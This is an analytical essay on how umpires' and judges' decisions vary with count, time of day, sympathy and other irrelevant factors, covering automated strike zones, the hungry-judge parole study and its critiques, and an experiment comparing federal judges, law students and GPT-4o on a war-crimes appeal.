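Replacing a variable zone with a fixed one helps some batters and hurts others. The league puts the ABS zone at 443 square inches, or 3.08 square feet, nearly the same as the average John Walsh found for umpires over all counts in 2010. If his figures for each count still held, a machine calling every pitch would give a batter at 0-2 a zone 27% larger than umpires did, and a batter at 3-0 a zone 13% smaller. The comparison is rough because Walsh's data are old and cover only right-handed batters. The league's guide compares the two zones only at 2-2, where the umpires' zone was 449 square inches, so the change is tiny.

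### Full automation in Korea

The Korea Baseball Organization (KBO) introduced ABS for the 2024 season. An umpire still stands behind the catcher, but he announces the system's calls. The KBO's strike zone is taller and wider than the American one. For a batter of 180 centimetres, the league average, it is about 16% larger once the width of the ball is included, although the KBO also requires a pitch to cross a second plane, which offsets some of the difference. The same pitch can therefore be correctly called a strike in Korea and a ball in the United States.

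Lee, Han and Ko (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball*, compared the machine's calls with those of the umpires it replaced. They collected data on 2,515 KBO games, from 2021 to the middle of the 2024 season, and fitted a curve to the calls:

probability of a strike = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − α)))

Here d is the pitch's distance from the centre of the zone, α is the distance at which the curve crosses 50%, and β is the curve's steepness, which decreases as noise increases. Another parameter, in the distance measure, controls how round or square the zone's outline is.

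The machine's β was much higher than the umpires', and its zone was squarer, narrower and slightly higher. Umpires called strikes on 57% of pitches in the three inches just inside the top edge in 2023, and the machine called strikes on 80% in 2024. Just below the bottom edge, the share called strikes fell from 10% to under 1%. Near the top of the zone, calls on curveballs changed the most, from 46% strikes to 85%. Curveballs drop sharply as they reach the plate, and umpires had apparently judged them by where they ended up.

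In a band inside the zone, the machine called only 80% of pitches strikes. This is probably because Lee, Han and Ko drew one zone for a batter of average height, while the machine used each batter's own zone. They also left out the second plane. Their figures therefore make the machine look less consistent than it was.

Cho and Lee found that one circumstance besides the count, the batter's handedness, had also affected umpires' calls. In 2021 and 2022, umpires called fewer strikes on inside pitches to left-handed batters than to right-handed ones, but in 2024 the difference was no longer detectable. Their finding that the count has not affected Korean calls since 2024 is not very surprising, because the rule that the machine applies doesn't include the count.

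A careless researcher could mistakenly find a count effect in the machine's calls. A steep curveball can cross the middle of the plate inside the zone and drop below it before reaching the back, which makes it a ball under the Korean rule. If pitchers throw more of these with two strikes, a researcher who looked only at the middle of the plate would see fewer called strikes in those counts and might mistake this for leniency.

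Korean fans had also complained about what they call the "umpire's quitting instinct." When one team is far ahead in the bottom of the ninth inning, umpires often call a very wide strike zone to end the game sooner, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eliminating Bias and Fairness Disputes in Ball Calls*. The complaints are weak evidence that umpires did this, but the machine's zone doesn't depend on the score.

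### Star hitters

The same article describes how star players resisted QuesTec, an earlier camera system meant to remove umpires' biases. Stars may have benefited from those biases. Jimin Song and Richard Paulsen, who study sport at the University of Michigan, used Korea's switch to automated calls to test whether umpires had favoured famous hitters. The university's *Batter Up, Bias Down* (2026) calls the switch an unexpected opportunity to study bias in officiating.

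Song and Paulsen compared top hitters' results in 2023 and 2024. Popular Science reports that these players walked less, struck out more and reached base less often once the automated system (ABS) made the calls. Their overall hitting performance changed less, and Song and Paulsen infer that the decline came from the calls rather than the players. Song said that umpires may have given big-name batters more favourable calls on borderline pitches before ABS. Prominent pitchers showed no similar decline, which the researchers attribute to pitchers' performance varying more or to pitchers having fewer chances to show a decline.

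The change between the two seasons could have other explanations. Players who stand out in one year tend to do a little worse in the next, because some of their success was luck. But that would usually lower their hitting along with their walks, so the smaller change in hitting makes this explanation less likely. The new strike zone is a more serious problem, because every hitter faced more high strikes in 2024, and those who had succeeded by knowing the umpires' zone may have lost more than others. The most direct test would compare calls on stars and ordinary hitters for pitches at the same location, before and after the change.

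Favouring stars can also be reasonable when an umpire is unsure of the call. If a star is better than most batters at telling balls from strikes, his decision not to swing is stronger evidence that the pitch was a ball. An umpire who couldn't see exactly where the pitch went would therefore be right more often if he gave the star the benefit of the doubt. The Korean results don't show whether umpires reason this way or are in awe of famous players, because accurate tracking removes the effect in either case. Song and Paulsen suggest blind performance reviews as a remedy for similar favouritism at work, but these would also remove the useful information in a reputation.

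### Appeals in the United States

Each American team starts a game with two challenges. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and he must tap his cap or helmet within about two seconds, without help from the dugout. His team loses a challenge only if the system confirms the call. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning. In the 2025 spring-training trial, a challenge took 14 seconds on average, and the system failed to track four pitches out of 88,534.

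In the first regular season, players made 10,557 challenges, about 4.35 a game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) gives success rates of 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers, who rarely challenged. Some clubs had told their pitchers to leave challenges to the catcher, who has a better view. Batters won a higher share of their challenges in the playoffs than in the regular season, and teams challenged more often, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

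Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the 54% is not the share of all calls that umpires get wrong. In 2025, the last season before challenges, umpires were right on a record 92.83% of calls, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. The spring-training figures imply roughly 158 taken pitches a game, which at that accuracy would mean about 11 mistakes. Challenges reversed about 2.3 calls a game in 2026, so if umpires were about as accurate as before, about four out of five mistakes stood.

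Players' skill at challenging calls now partly determines which mistakes stand. The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers with at least 75. The league estimates that challenges during the season gained Cincinnati a net 16.8 runs and lost Cleveland 13.4. A lenient call for a batter with two strikes can therefore stand because the catcher misjudged the pitch or because his team had already used up its challenges.

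### The count after challenges arrived

Clemens measured how the called zone changed in the first month. He compared calls made up to April 25 in 2025 and 2026, using only batters who played in both seasons. He divided each pitch's height by the batter's height so that pitches to tall and short batters could be plotted on one map. He then split the map into a 121-by-121 grid, smoothed the calls across neighbouring cells and drew a line where the chance of a strike was 50%.

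For a six-foot batter, the area inside the line fell from 454 to 439 square inches, close to the 437 that the ABS definition implies. Clemens repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the games and put the likely reduction at between 8 and 22 square inches. He also restored the umpires' original calls on challenged pitches, and the zone hardly changed. The zone had shrunk because umpires changed their initial calls, as challenges had corrected too few calls to matter.

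Clemens found that the top and bottom of the zone had moved down, but this may partly reflect a change in measurement. The league's data place the zone at the front of the plate for seasons before 2026 and at the middle from 2026 on (Baseball Savant, 2026). A fastball falls nearly an inch between those points. If the pitch locations moved in the same way and he didn't correct for it, an unchanged zone would appear to have dropped. The shift would affect the zone's area much less, because its top and bottom would move together.

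Measuring the zone at each count is harder, because batters with two strikes rarely let a close pitch go, and the few they do take may be unusual. Clemens adjusted for this with a model of how likely batters are to swing at each pitch. If batters would take a certain kind of pitch only one time in five, each one they took counted five times.

The 2026 strike zone was 8% smaller than the 2025 zone with no strikes on the batter, but only 1% smaller with two strikes. With three balls it was slightly larger, but by too little to distinguish from no change. Clemens concluded that umpires' habit of tightening the zone with two strikes "is vanishing." He was confident that there was an effect but not of its size, because dividing the pitches by count left small samples.

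"Vanishing" looks too strong. In Guy Molyneux's figures from the early 2010s, the zone at 0-2 was 32% smaller than the zone on the first pitch. Shrinking the first-pitch zone by 8% and the 0-2 zone by 1% would still leave the 0-2 zone more than a quarter smaller. Clemens's percentages would eliminate the gap only if the two-strike zone had been just 7% smaller in 2025. The gap may have narrowed since Molyneux's time, but *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* found that the count still affected American umpires in 2026. The narrowing in Clemens's figures came from umpires calling a smaller zone for batters with no strikes, while the zone for batters with two strikes barely changed.

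As another check, Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) groups 4,452 challenges through mid-June by the count before the pitch. Batters challenge called strikes, while catchers and pitchers challenge called balls.

| Count | Batters' challenges | Won | Catchers' and pitchers' challenges | Won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-0 | 199 | 62% | 229 | 54% |
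| 0-1 | 202 | 43% | 289 | 69% |
| 2-0 | 79 | 66% | 108 | 47% |
| 0-2 | 114 | 45% | 130 | 59% |
| 3-2 | 213 | 37% | 197 | 40% |

Batters won a larger share of their challenges than the fielding side did at 1-0 (one ball, no strikes), but a far smaller share at 0-1. This pattern is consistent with umpires still calling too many strikes at 1-0 and too few at 0-1. If they used the same zone at every count, the pattern should be reversed. True strikes are rarer at 0-1 than at 1-0, so strike calls would be wrong more often at 0-1 and ball calls less often.

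These rates also depend on how willing players are to make weak challenges. At a full count, where the call decides the batter's turn, both sides lost most of their challenges, probably because they were willing to risk weak ones. The stakes at 1-0 and 0-1 are more alike, so this willingness is less likely to explain the difference between those counts.

### How review changes the judge

Top tennis tournaments made a similar change when they began letting players appeal line calls to Hawk-Eye. David Almog and co-authors found that umpires then made fewer mistakes overall, but that their remaining mistakes shifted from wrongly calling balls out to wrongly calling them in. Umpires may find it especially embarrassing to have a wrong "out" call overturned, because the call stops a rally that should have continued.

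Baseball umpires have the same reason to avoid being overruled, which gives them an incentive to learn the ABS zone but not to ignore the count. An umpire who can't see exactly where a pitch went can use the count to guess better, and he'll be overruled less often as a result. Fear of being overruled should discourage only adjustments that make him less accurate, such as those due to sympathy or reluctance.

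On this reasoning, the large zone with three balls should have shrunk first, because by Molyneux's estimates umpires gain a lot of accuracy from tightening the zone at 0-2 and almost none from enlarging it at 3-0. But Clemens found that the three-ball zone stayed the same while the difference between two-strike and no-strike counts narrowed. His samples were small, and his three-ball counts include 3-2, where the batter also has two strikes. If the pattern persists in larger samples, the wish to avoid being overruled can't be the whole explanation.

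### Who chose the challenge system

The league first tested full automation in the independent Atlantic League in 2019, and the challenge system in the Florida State League in 2022. It tried both in Triple-A, the level just below the majors, in 2023 and 2024, and had set full automation aside by the end of 2024. The Joint Competition Committee approved the challenge system for the major leagues in September 2025. The clubs have six seats on the committee, the players four and the umpires one, and some of the players' representatives voted for the system.

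The league surveyed fans during spring training in 2025, and 69% wanted baseball to go ahead with full ABS, while 31% wanted to continue with human umpires. When it surveyed Triple-A players and coaches in May 2023, only 16% preferred full ABS, 60% preferred the challenge system, and 24% wanted umpires to make every call without review.

The results for fans and players aren't directly comparable, because the fans chose between two options and the players among three. This may partly explain why fans appeared to want a machine to call every pitch and the people on the field didn't. If the players had been unable to choose the challenge system, their support for full ABS could have been anywhere from 16% to 76%, depending on how the 60% who chose challenges divided. The fans had also just been watching games with challenges, which 72% of them said had improved their experience, so some may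 have been voting for what they had seen. According to the league's own guide, fans as well as players clearly preferred challenges in minor-league testing.

Fans' tolerance for challenges also influenced how many mistaken calls players could correct. In Triple-A surveys, 71% of fans said a game should have no more than four challenges. Thirty percent of games stayed within that limit when each team had three challenges, compared with 62% when each had two, and the league chose the lower number.

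One of the league's reasons for keeping human calls is that fans and baseball people want umpiring to involve some feel for the game. Another is that full ABS produced more walks in the minor leagues, which made games longer just after a new pitch clock had shortened them. A slightly larger automated zone would presumably have reduced the walks, which weakens the second argument.

The players' main objection was that having a machine make every call would make pitch framing worthless. Framing is the catcher's skill of receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike, and many catchers have spent years mastering it. It works by getting umpires to make mistakes, so protecting it means accepting some wrong calls. None of the reasons in the league's guide involves the count, but keeping the umpires also preserved much of their tendency to adjust their calls to it.

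## Parole and sentencing decisions that vary with the time or the day

In court, as in baseball, apparent leniency may come from differences between the cases. Critics have raised this problem with the most famous study of judges who seem more lenient at certain hours.

### The hungry judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. Most were decisions on parole, and the rest concerned changes to a prisoner's conditions, such as removing a tracking device. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

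At the start of each session, the judges granted about 65% of requests. The share fell steadily to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Every judge granted more requests at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to.

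The regression results differ between the three sessions, although the sessions look alike in the graph. Compared with prisoners who came fourth or later in the same session, the first prisoner after lunch had about 18 times the odds of a favourable ruling, while the first prisoner of the day had 2.3 times the odds.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that making decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easier answer, which is to refuse the request and leave things as they are. Favourable rulings averaged 7.4 minutes and 90 words, while unfavourable ones averaged 5.2 minutes and 47 words. The number of cases since the break predicted refusals better than the number of minutes did, which fits this explanation, although the two rise together. The data could not separate the effect of food from that of rest or a better mood, so they do not show that hunger was the cause, despite the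 name "hungry judge effect".

The "nearly zero" figure also sounds harsher than it was, because the researchers counted postponed decisions as refusals. Almost half of the refusals were postponements, typically for about a month.

### Prisoners without lawyers

The study's conclusion depends on the order of cases being arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues said that the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer happened to arrive, and that the judge learned nothing about a case until the prisoner came in. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in the same year, after interviewing people who worked with the boards. Chatziathanasiou (2022) recounts in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they learned a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. In their data, unrepresented prisoners won 15%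 of the time, compared with 35% for represented ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented the strongest cases first.

The original authors replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but they did not say whether it had become smaller. They also denied that the prison of origin determined the order of cases, though they had that information for only five of the 50 days.

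Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported approval rates of 35% for prisoners with lawyers and 15% for those without. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, that difference would lower the approval rate by 20 percentage points, while the original study reported a drop of about 60. Lawyers putting their best cases first could account for some of the remainder, but nobody has measured how much.

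### Whether the effect is too large

Lakens (2017) argued in *impossibly hungry judges* that no psychological mechanism is strong enough to cut the chance of a favourable ruling from 65% to 5% within a session. He relied on a calculation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016). The odds of a favourable ruling are 65 to 35 at the start of a session and 5 to 95 at the end, so they are about 35 times as high at the start. Dividing the natural logarithm of 35 by 1.81 converts this ratio into a Cohen's d of about 2, meaning that the two averages differ by about two standard deviations.

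Dutch men of 21 are on average 13 centimetres taller than Dutch women of the same age, which is also a d of about 2. Lakens wrote that if hunger affected people's minds as much as sex affects their height, nobody would schedule surgery or lessons before lunch. Laboratory research gives little support for an effect of any size. When 23 laboratories ran the same test of mental depletion on 2,142 people, the average d was 0.04.

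The comparison with height is imperfect because Cohen's d for rulings compares the change during a session with how much the cases differ in the judge's eyes. If most cases look much the same to her, a slight change in how strict she feels can reverse many rulings and make d large. But the Israeli cases did differ in ways that mattered to the judges, such as the number of previous imprisonments. The size of the fall is a good reason to doubt that tiredness caused all of it, but it is weak support for Lakens's conclusion that the finding should simply be dismissed.

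### How an unbiased judge could produce the same curve

Glöckner showed that approvals could fall during a session even if the judge's leniency stayed the same. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who wants to take her break on time will postpone a case that looks long until afterwards. The last cases of a session will then be mostly short ones, which are mostly refusals.

The effect appears even in an example simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a session lasts 20 minutes, every favourable ruling takes seven minutes and every refusal takes five. Cases arrive in random order, 36% of them deserve a favourable ruling, and the judge always decides correctly. She can tell from the thickness of the file how long the next case will take. If it won't fit in the time left, she makes it the first case of the next session.

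Two cases always fit. If both are favourable, six minutes remain, which is only enough for a refusal. If the first three cases are all refusals, five minutes remain, which is again only enough for a refusal. After any other three cases, there is no time for a fourth. In 1,000 such sessions, the judge's record would look like this on average:

| Position in session | Cases heard | Favourable rulings | Share favourable |
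| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 | 449 | 45% |
| Second | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
| Third | 942 | 302 | 32% |
| Fourth | 144 | 0 | 0% |

The judge treats every prisoner correctly and grants 36% of requests overall, but her approval rate still falls from 45% to zero between breaks and recovers after each one. Of 1,000 sessions, about 139 open with a favourable case that didn't fit into the previous session. Of the other 861, 36% open with a favourable case by chance, which brings the total to 449, or about 45%.

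Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in hour-long sessions, with rulings of varying length. Nearly any case could be finished when 15 minutes remained, but with five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases and 46% of unfavourable ones could be, so the chance that the next case heard would be favourable dropped from 36% to about 13%.

He also found a problem with the original graph, which left out the last 5% of cases in each session because few sessions ran that long. A case that runs into the break is more likely to be a long one, and long cases are more often approved, so the omission removed more approvals than refusals. In his simulations, it produced a decline of about 15 points even when the judge couldn't foresee how long a case would take, provided that consecutive rulings resembled each other slightly.

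Without that omission, Glöckner's explanation works only if the judge or her staff had some idea of what was coming, and Danziger and colleagues say they did not. It also can't easily explain why approvals were so high in the first case of the day, since a board is unlikely to hold a case over until the next morning. Glöckner estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, which would leave some of the decline unexplained.

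### New data from the same setting

Two of the three researchers from the original study have since tested the finding on 804 newly collected parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports that the approval rate fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30% late in it. Glöckner's conversion puts this at a d of about 0.7, which is still large but no longer absurdly so. With other characteristics held constant, each additional case since the last break lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

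Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners with lawyers tended to be heard early in a session. The first three prisoners were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners, and those with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplied together, these figures would explain a gap of only about three points between early and later prisoners, and approvals declined among prisoners both with and without lawyers.

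The new tests of Glöckner's explanation are less convincing. Meier and colleagues removed the last five minutes of each session and found a similar decline, but Glöckner had shown that cutting off the end of a session can itself create such a decline. They also checked whether cases became shorter as a session went on, as his explanation predicts, and found no sign that they did. But if favourable rulings take about two minutes longer than refusals, a 30-point fall in approvals would shorten the average case by only about 40 seconds. Their estimate was too imprecise to detect a change that small.

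Another of their results suggests that the order was not arbitrary. Prisoners who appeared later in a session were more likely to return to prison after their release, by about one percentage point for each position. Meier and colleagues infer that refusing parole makes people more likely to reoffend. They estimate that granting parole to a borderline prisoner lowers his chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points, although only half of the prisoners who served their full sentences returned at all. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and borderline prisoners may be unusual. It is at least as likely that the prisoners who came late were worse risks in ways that the judges noticed but the files didn't record. Meier and colleagues reply that these hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to fully explain the decline in approvals.

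### A hundred thousand bail decisions

A much larger study found a smaller effect and no sign that meals matter. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, examined 96,318 arraignments, the hearings where a judge decides whether someone just arrested may go free until trial. The 41 judges worked in a large American city where defendants appear roughly in order of arrest.

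The judges released far more people at the start of a shift than several hours later, mostly because defendants with different charges and criminal records appeared at different hours. After adjusting for charges and records, Shroff and Vamvourellis found that release rates fell by about six percentage points in the three hours before lunch and again before dinner.

Release rates did not recover after the judges took a break of an hour or more to rest and eat, and they stayed level for the rest of the shift. If hunger or tiredness had caused the decline, the rate should have jumped after the meal. The judges' agreement with prosecutors' bail requests also didn't change with the hour, although tired judges might agree more often because it is easier.

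A modest decline during some sessions therefore looks real, although its cause is unknown and some of it may come from unrecorded differences between cases. The drop to zero has not been replicated, and the American results are strong evidence against hunger as the explanation.

### One decision after another

A decision can depend on the previous case as well as the number of cases. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had just granted asylum to someone else. The researchers attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, though they could not entirely rule out that an ordinary case looks weak after a strong one.

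The effect is small, but it appeared in three unrelated professions, and the case heard before an asylum applicant's has no bearing on whether he faces persecution. The effect doesn't hold in every court. Meier and colleagues found that judges in Israel were more likely to grant parole if they had granted it to the previous prisoner. They also cite a study by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were harsher to people they heard earlier in the day, the reverse of the parole boards' pattern.

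### Heat, lost sleep and lost matches

A reported link between hot weather and harsher decisions by American immigration judges disappeared when Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, re-examined the data, corrected errors and added many more years of cases. Heyes and Saberian's 2019 study of some 207,000 cases had found that a rise of 10°F reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. Spamann called his reply *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)*, but the 6.55% figure is still commonly cited, including in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026).

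Cho, Barnes and Guanara reported in 2017 that American federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when people have slept less. Spamann showed that this result depended on how the study transformed sentence lengths and which cases it left out. In the years after the study's data ended, sentences on those Mondays were slightly shorter than usual.

Eren and Mocan's 2018 study of football and sentencing is harder to dismiss. In Louisiana juvenile court decisions from 1996 to 2012, they found that sentences were about a month longer on average in the week after Louisiana State University unexpectedly lost a game. Losses that bookmakers had expected made no difference, and judges who had studied at the university accounted for the effect. Both findings are what we would expect if disappointment made judges harsher. Black defendants bore most of the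 effect. But the evidence comes from one team in one state and includes few unexpected losses.

Anyone with a database of court decisions can test whether rulings vary with hundreds of circumstances, including the weather, the calendar and sports results, and a few will correlate by chance. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave longer sentences to defendants whose first initial matched their own. Chatziathanasiou contrasts such work with research on judges' political views, which is supported by a theory and many studies with consistent results.

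### Birthdays and Ramadan

Chen and Philippe's *Clash of Norms* (2018) found that French and American courts gave slightly lighter sentences to defendants sentenced on their birthdays than to those sentenced on nearby days. A judge might be willing to admit to this kind of leniency. In American federal courts, judges tended to shorten the part of a sentence given in days but not the part given in months.

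*Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) covers about half a million cases. Muslims fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan, which moves through the seasons because the Islamic year is shorter than the solar one. The length of the daily fast therefore varies with the year and the court's latitude, regardless of the merits of the cases. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer. Higher courts did not overturn these rulings more often than others, and the people acquitted were not more likely to reoffend.

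These judges became more lenient while going without food and water all day, so hunger evidently doesn't make judges harsh in every setting. They may have been responding to Ramadan as a month in which Muslims are supposed to be forgiving.

A useful test is whether the judge could give the reason in open court. Refusing parole "because you are my twentieth case" or because of the result of Saturday's match would be grounds for an appeal. A judge who said she was taking three days off a sentence because it was the defendant's birthday would probably get a few smiles, since most people share the custom and the defendant would understand it as a kindness. Such mercy still may not belong in a court. Who is sentenced on a birthday depends on the court's timetable, and a man convicted of the same crime whose hearing fell a day later could fairly ask why he should serve longer.

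Ramadan is a harder case because many people in Pakistan would accept forgiveness as a reason for leniency, but the criminal code doesn't mention the month, and an acquittal is supposed to mean that the prosecution failed to prove its case. If fasting makes judges demand stronger proof, defendants tried in other months can be convicted on weaker evidence. The additional acquittals didn't lead to extra reversals, which suggests that they were at least legally sound. It may equally mean that the judges were convicting too readily during the rest of the year.

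The fasting and birthday findings rest on large samples and on comparisons that are hard to fault. The evidence on runs of asylum decisions is also fairly strong. The heat and clock-change findings have not held up, and the football result needs to be tested with another team.

### Hungry judges as an argument for machines

People who want algorithms in court often mention the Israeli parole study because machines don't get hungry. Chatziathanasiou gives the example of the economist Jennifer Doleac, who answered worries about biased algorithms by pointing out that human judges are biased too, and that hunger and football results affect their decisions. By October 2021, the Israeli study had more than 1,400 citations. Daniel Kahneman, who had edited it for the journal, also described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

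Chatziathanasiou objects to this use of the study, first because it misdescribes what is wrong with courts. He calls this "problem gerrymandering", which means choosing the account of a problem that makes a favoured solution look necessary. If Israel had handed parole to an algorithm because of the study, it would have taken on the risks of automation, perhaps without fixing anything. He also worries that exaggerated accounts of bad judging weaken public trust, which judges' independence depends on. Far-right politicians in Germany have already cited hungry judges in calling for less money for the courts and harsher sentences.

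His first argument is sound, and it would hold even if the study were correct. A court whose judges tire after ten cases could schedule more breaks or shorter lists, which would cost far less than replacing the judges. An algorithm would not necessarily remove the problem either. If it were trained on past parole rulings without data on the order of the cases, it would treat the first and last prisoners of the morning alike, but it would be stricter with both than a rested judge.

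Chatziathanasiou goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect. Glöckner, his main authority, claimed only to explain part of the decline, and a smaller decline persists in the 2025 data. Chatziathanasiou's point about trust applies only to unreliable findings, as he acknowledges. A court with a real bias would deserve to lose some trust.

Other research provides better evidence that judges are inconsistent, so the case for automation does not depend on the study. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research finding that some American bail judges are systematically stricter than others, even in comparable cases. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews a wide range of experiments and field studies in which factors outside the law influenced judges. Most of these problems last all day, so meal breaks would not fix them.

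The strongest evidence for using algorithms comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of failing to appear or reoffending almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could cut such failures by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without more failures. A model trained only to predict the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, because it removed some of their inconsistency.

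These simulated gains have not yet appeared in court. In the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time and made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see it. The trial tested the score as advice, whereas the simulations replaced the judge. Replacing the judges in the trial would not have helped either, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the score alone would have recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges imposed it.

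## Sympathy in court: federal judges and language models given the same cases

Court records rarely show for certain why one defendant did better than another, because no two cases are alike. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving many judges the same invented case and randomly varying one detail. If the verdicts then differ between versions by more than chance would explain, that detail caused the difference.

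Legal scholars call it formalism when a judge decides by the legal rule alone, and realism when fairness, consequences or sympathy also play a part. Judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings about the parties, as *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes, but some experiments suggest that judges can't always do this. In one experiment, which its researchers described on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges considered a jail's policy of strip-searching every new inmate. They were more likely to strike it down when the challenger was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime. They knew that the ruling would cover all inmates either way.

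### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 American federal judges a much fuller case. Each judge acted as an appeals judge at the United Nations tribunal for the Yugoslav wars and had 50 minutes with the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and an earlier appeal decision.

The case closely followed that of Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army while it supplied Bosnian Serb forces who were attacking civilians. The tribunal convicted him in 2011 and acquitted him on appeal in 2013. In the experiment, a general in the same position was appealing against a 27-year sentence. The only legal question was whether someone aids and abets war crimes by knowingly supporting the army that commits them, or only by directing that support specifically at the crimes. Both sides agreed that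 the general hadn't directed his support at the crimes, so he should go free if the law required him to have done so.

About half the judges received an earlier decision of the same appeals court that rejected this requirement after a long review of the case law. The others received one that included the words "specifically directed" in a definition. Neither precedent was binding, but judges usually follow such decisions.

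Spamann and Klöhn also varied how sympathetic the general was. In one version he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a commission on reconciliation with Bosnia. In the other he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and later chaired a political party. None of these differences is relevant under the law of aiding and abetting.

But the two men differed in more than likeability. According to the experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026), Horvat had also met NATO officers to coordinate enforcement of a no-fly zone against Serbian violations. An American judge might have favoured him because he was a former ally rather than because he had regrets, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

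Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave it to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, running each version of the case 25 times. The rates and differences they report imply the following results.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges upholding conviction | Students upholding conviction | GPT-4o runs upholding conviction |
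| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horvat | Conviction | 4 of 10 | about 91% | 25 of 25 |
| Horvat | Acquittal | 5 of 6 | about 60% | 20 of 25 |
| Vuković | Conviction | 7 of 7 | about 92% | 24 of 25 |
| Vuković | Acquittal | 7 of 8 | about 61% | 18 of 25 |

The judges upheld 14 of Vuković's 15 convictions but only 9 of Horvat's 16. Precedent didn't move them in the expected direction, as they upheld 65% of convictions when it supported conviction and 86% when it supported acquittal. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. They were right about the students, who followed precedent and treated the two generals alike.

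### What 31 judges can show

Eight judges reversed the conviction, and seven of them had Horvat's case. If those eight reversals had fallen at random among the 31 judges, seven or more would have gone to Horvat about 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the choice of defendant mattered. But if two of the seven had affirmed the conviction instead, the figure would be 10%, which is too high for most researchers to count the result as a finding.

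Three judges voted to reverse but wrote reasons for upholding the conviction, so Spamann and Klöhn corrected the data accordingly. Posner and Saran estimate from the corrected votes that judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 61 points. The true difference could therefore be small or very large.

The result also depends heavily on the first row of the table, since six of the eight reversals came from judges who had Horvat's case and a precedent against him. When the precedent favoured acquittal, the judges treated the two men almost identically. Sympathy for Horvat alone does not easily explain why judges would free him more readily when the precedent was against him. Posner and Saran suggest that the small sample may explain this anomaly.

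The evidence that precedent had little influence is stronger. By the same analysis, the precedent for acquittal probably reduced the judges' rate of upholding convictions by no more than 11 percentage points, compared with about 32 for the students. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports a larger experiment of the same kind, with 299 judges from seven countries, which also found hardly any effect of precedent. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann 2023) reviews the few direct experiments on how much the law affects judges' decisions and calls the effect "puzzlingly weak."

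One exception comes from China, where the supreme court forbids judges to cite most earlier decisions. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 judges there. Of those who read a precedent strongly favouring the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the two groups that read weaker precedents. Only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

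By contrast, 61% of the American judges mentioned precedent in their written reasons, although it had no visible effect on their votes, and none mentioned the defendant's character. In both countries, judges' stated reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced their decisions. Anyone who trains a model on published opinions will face the same problem.

### GPT-4o as the appeals judge

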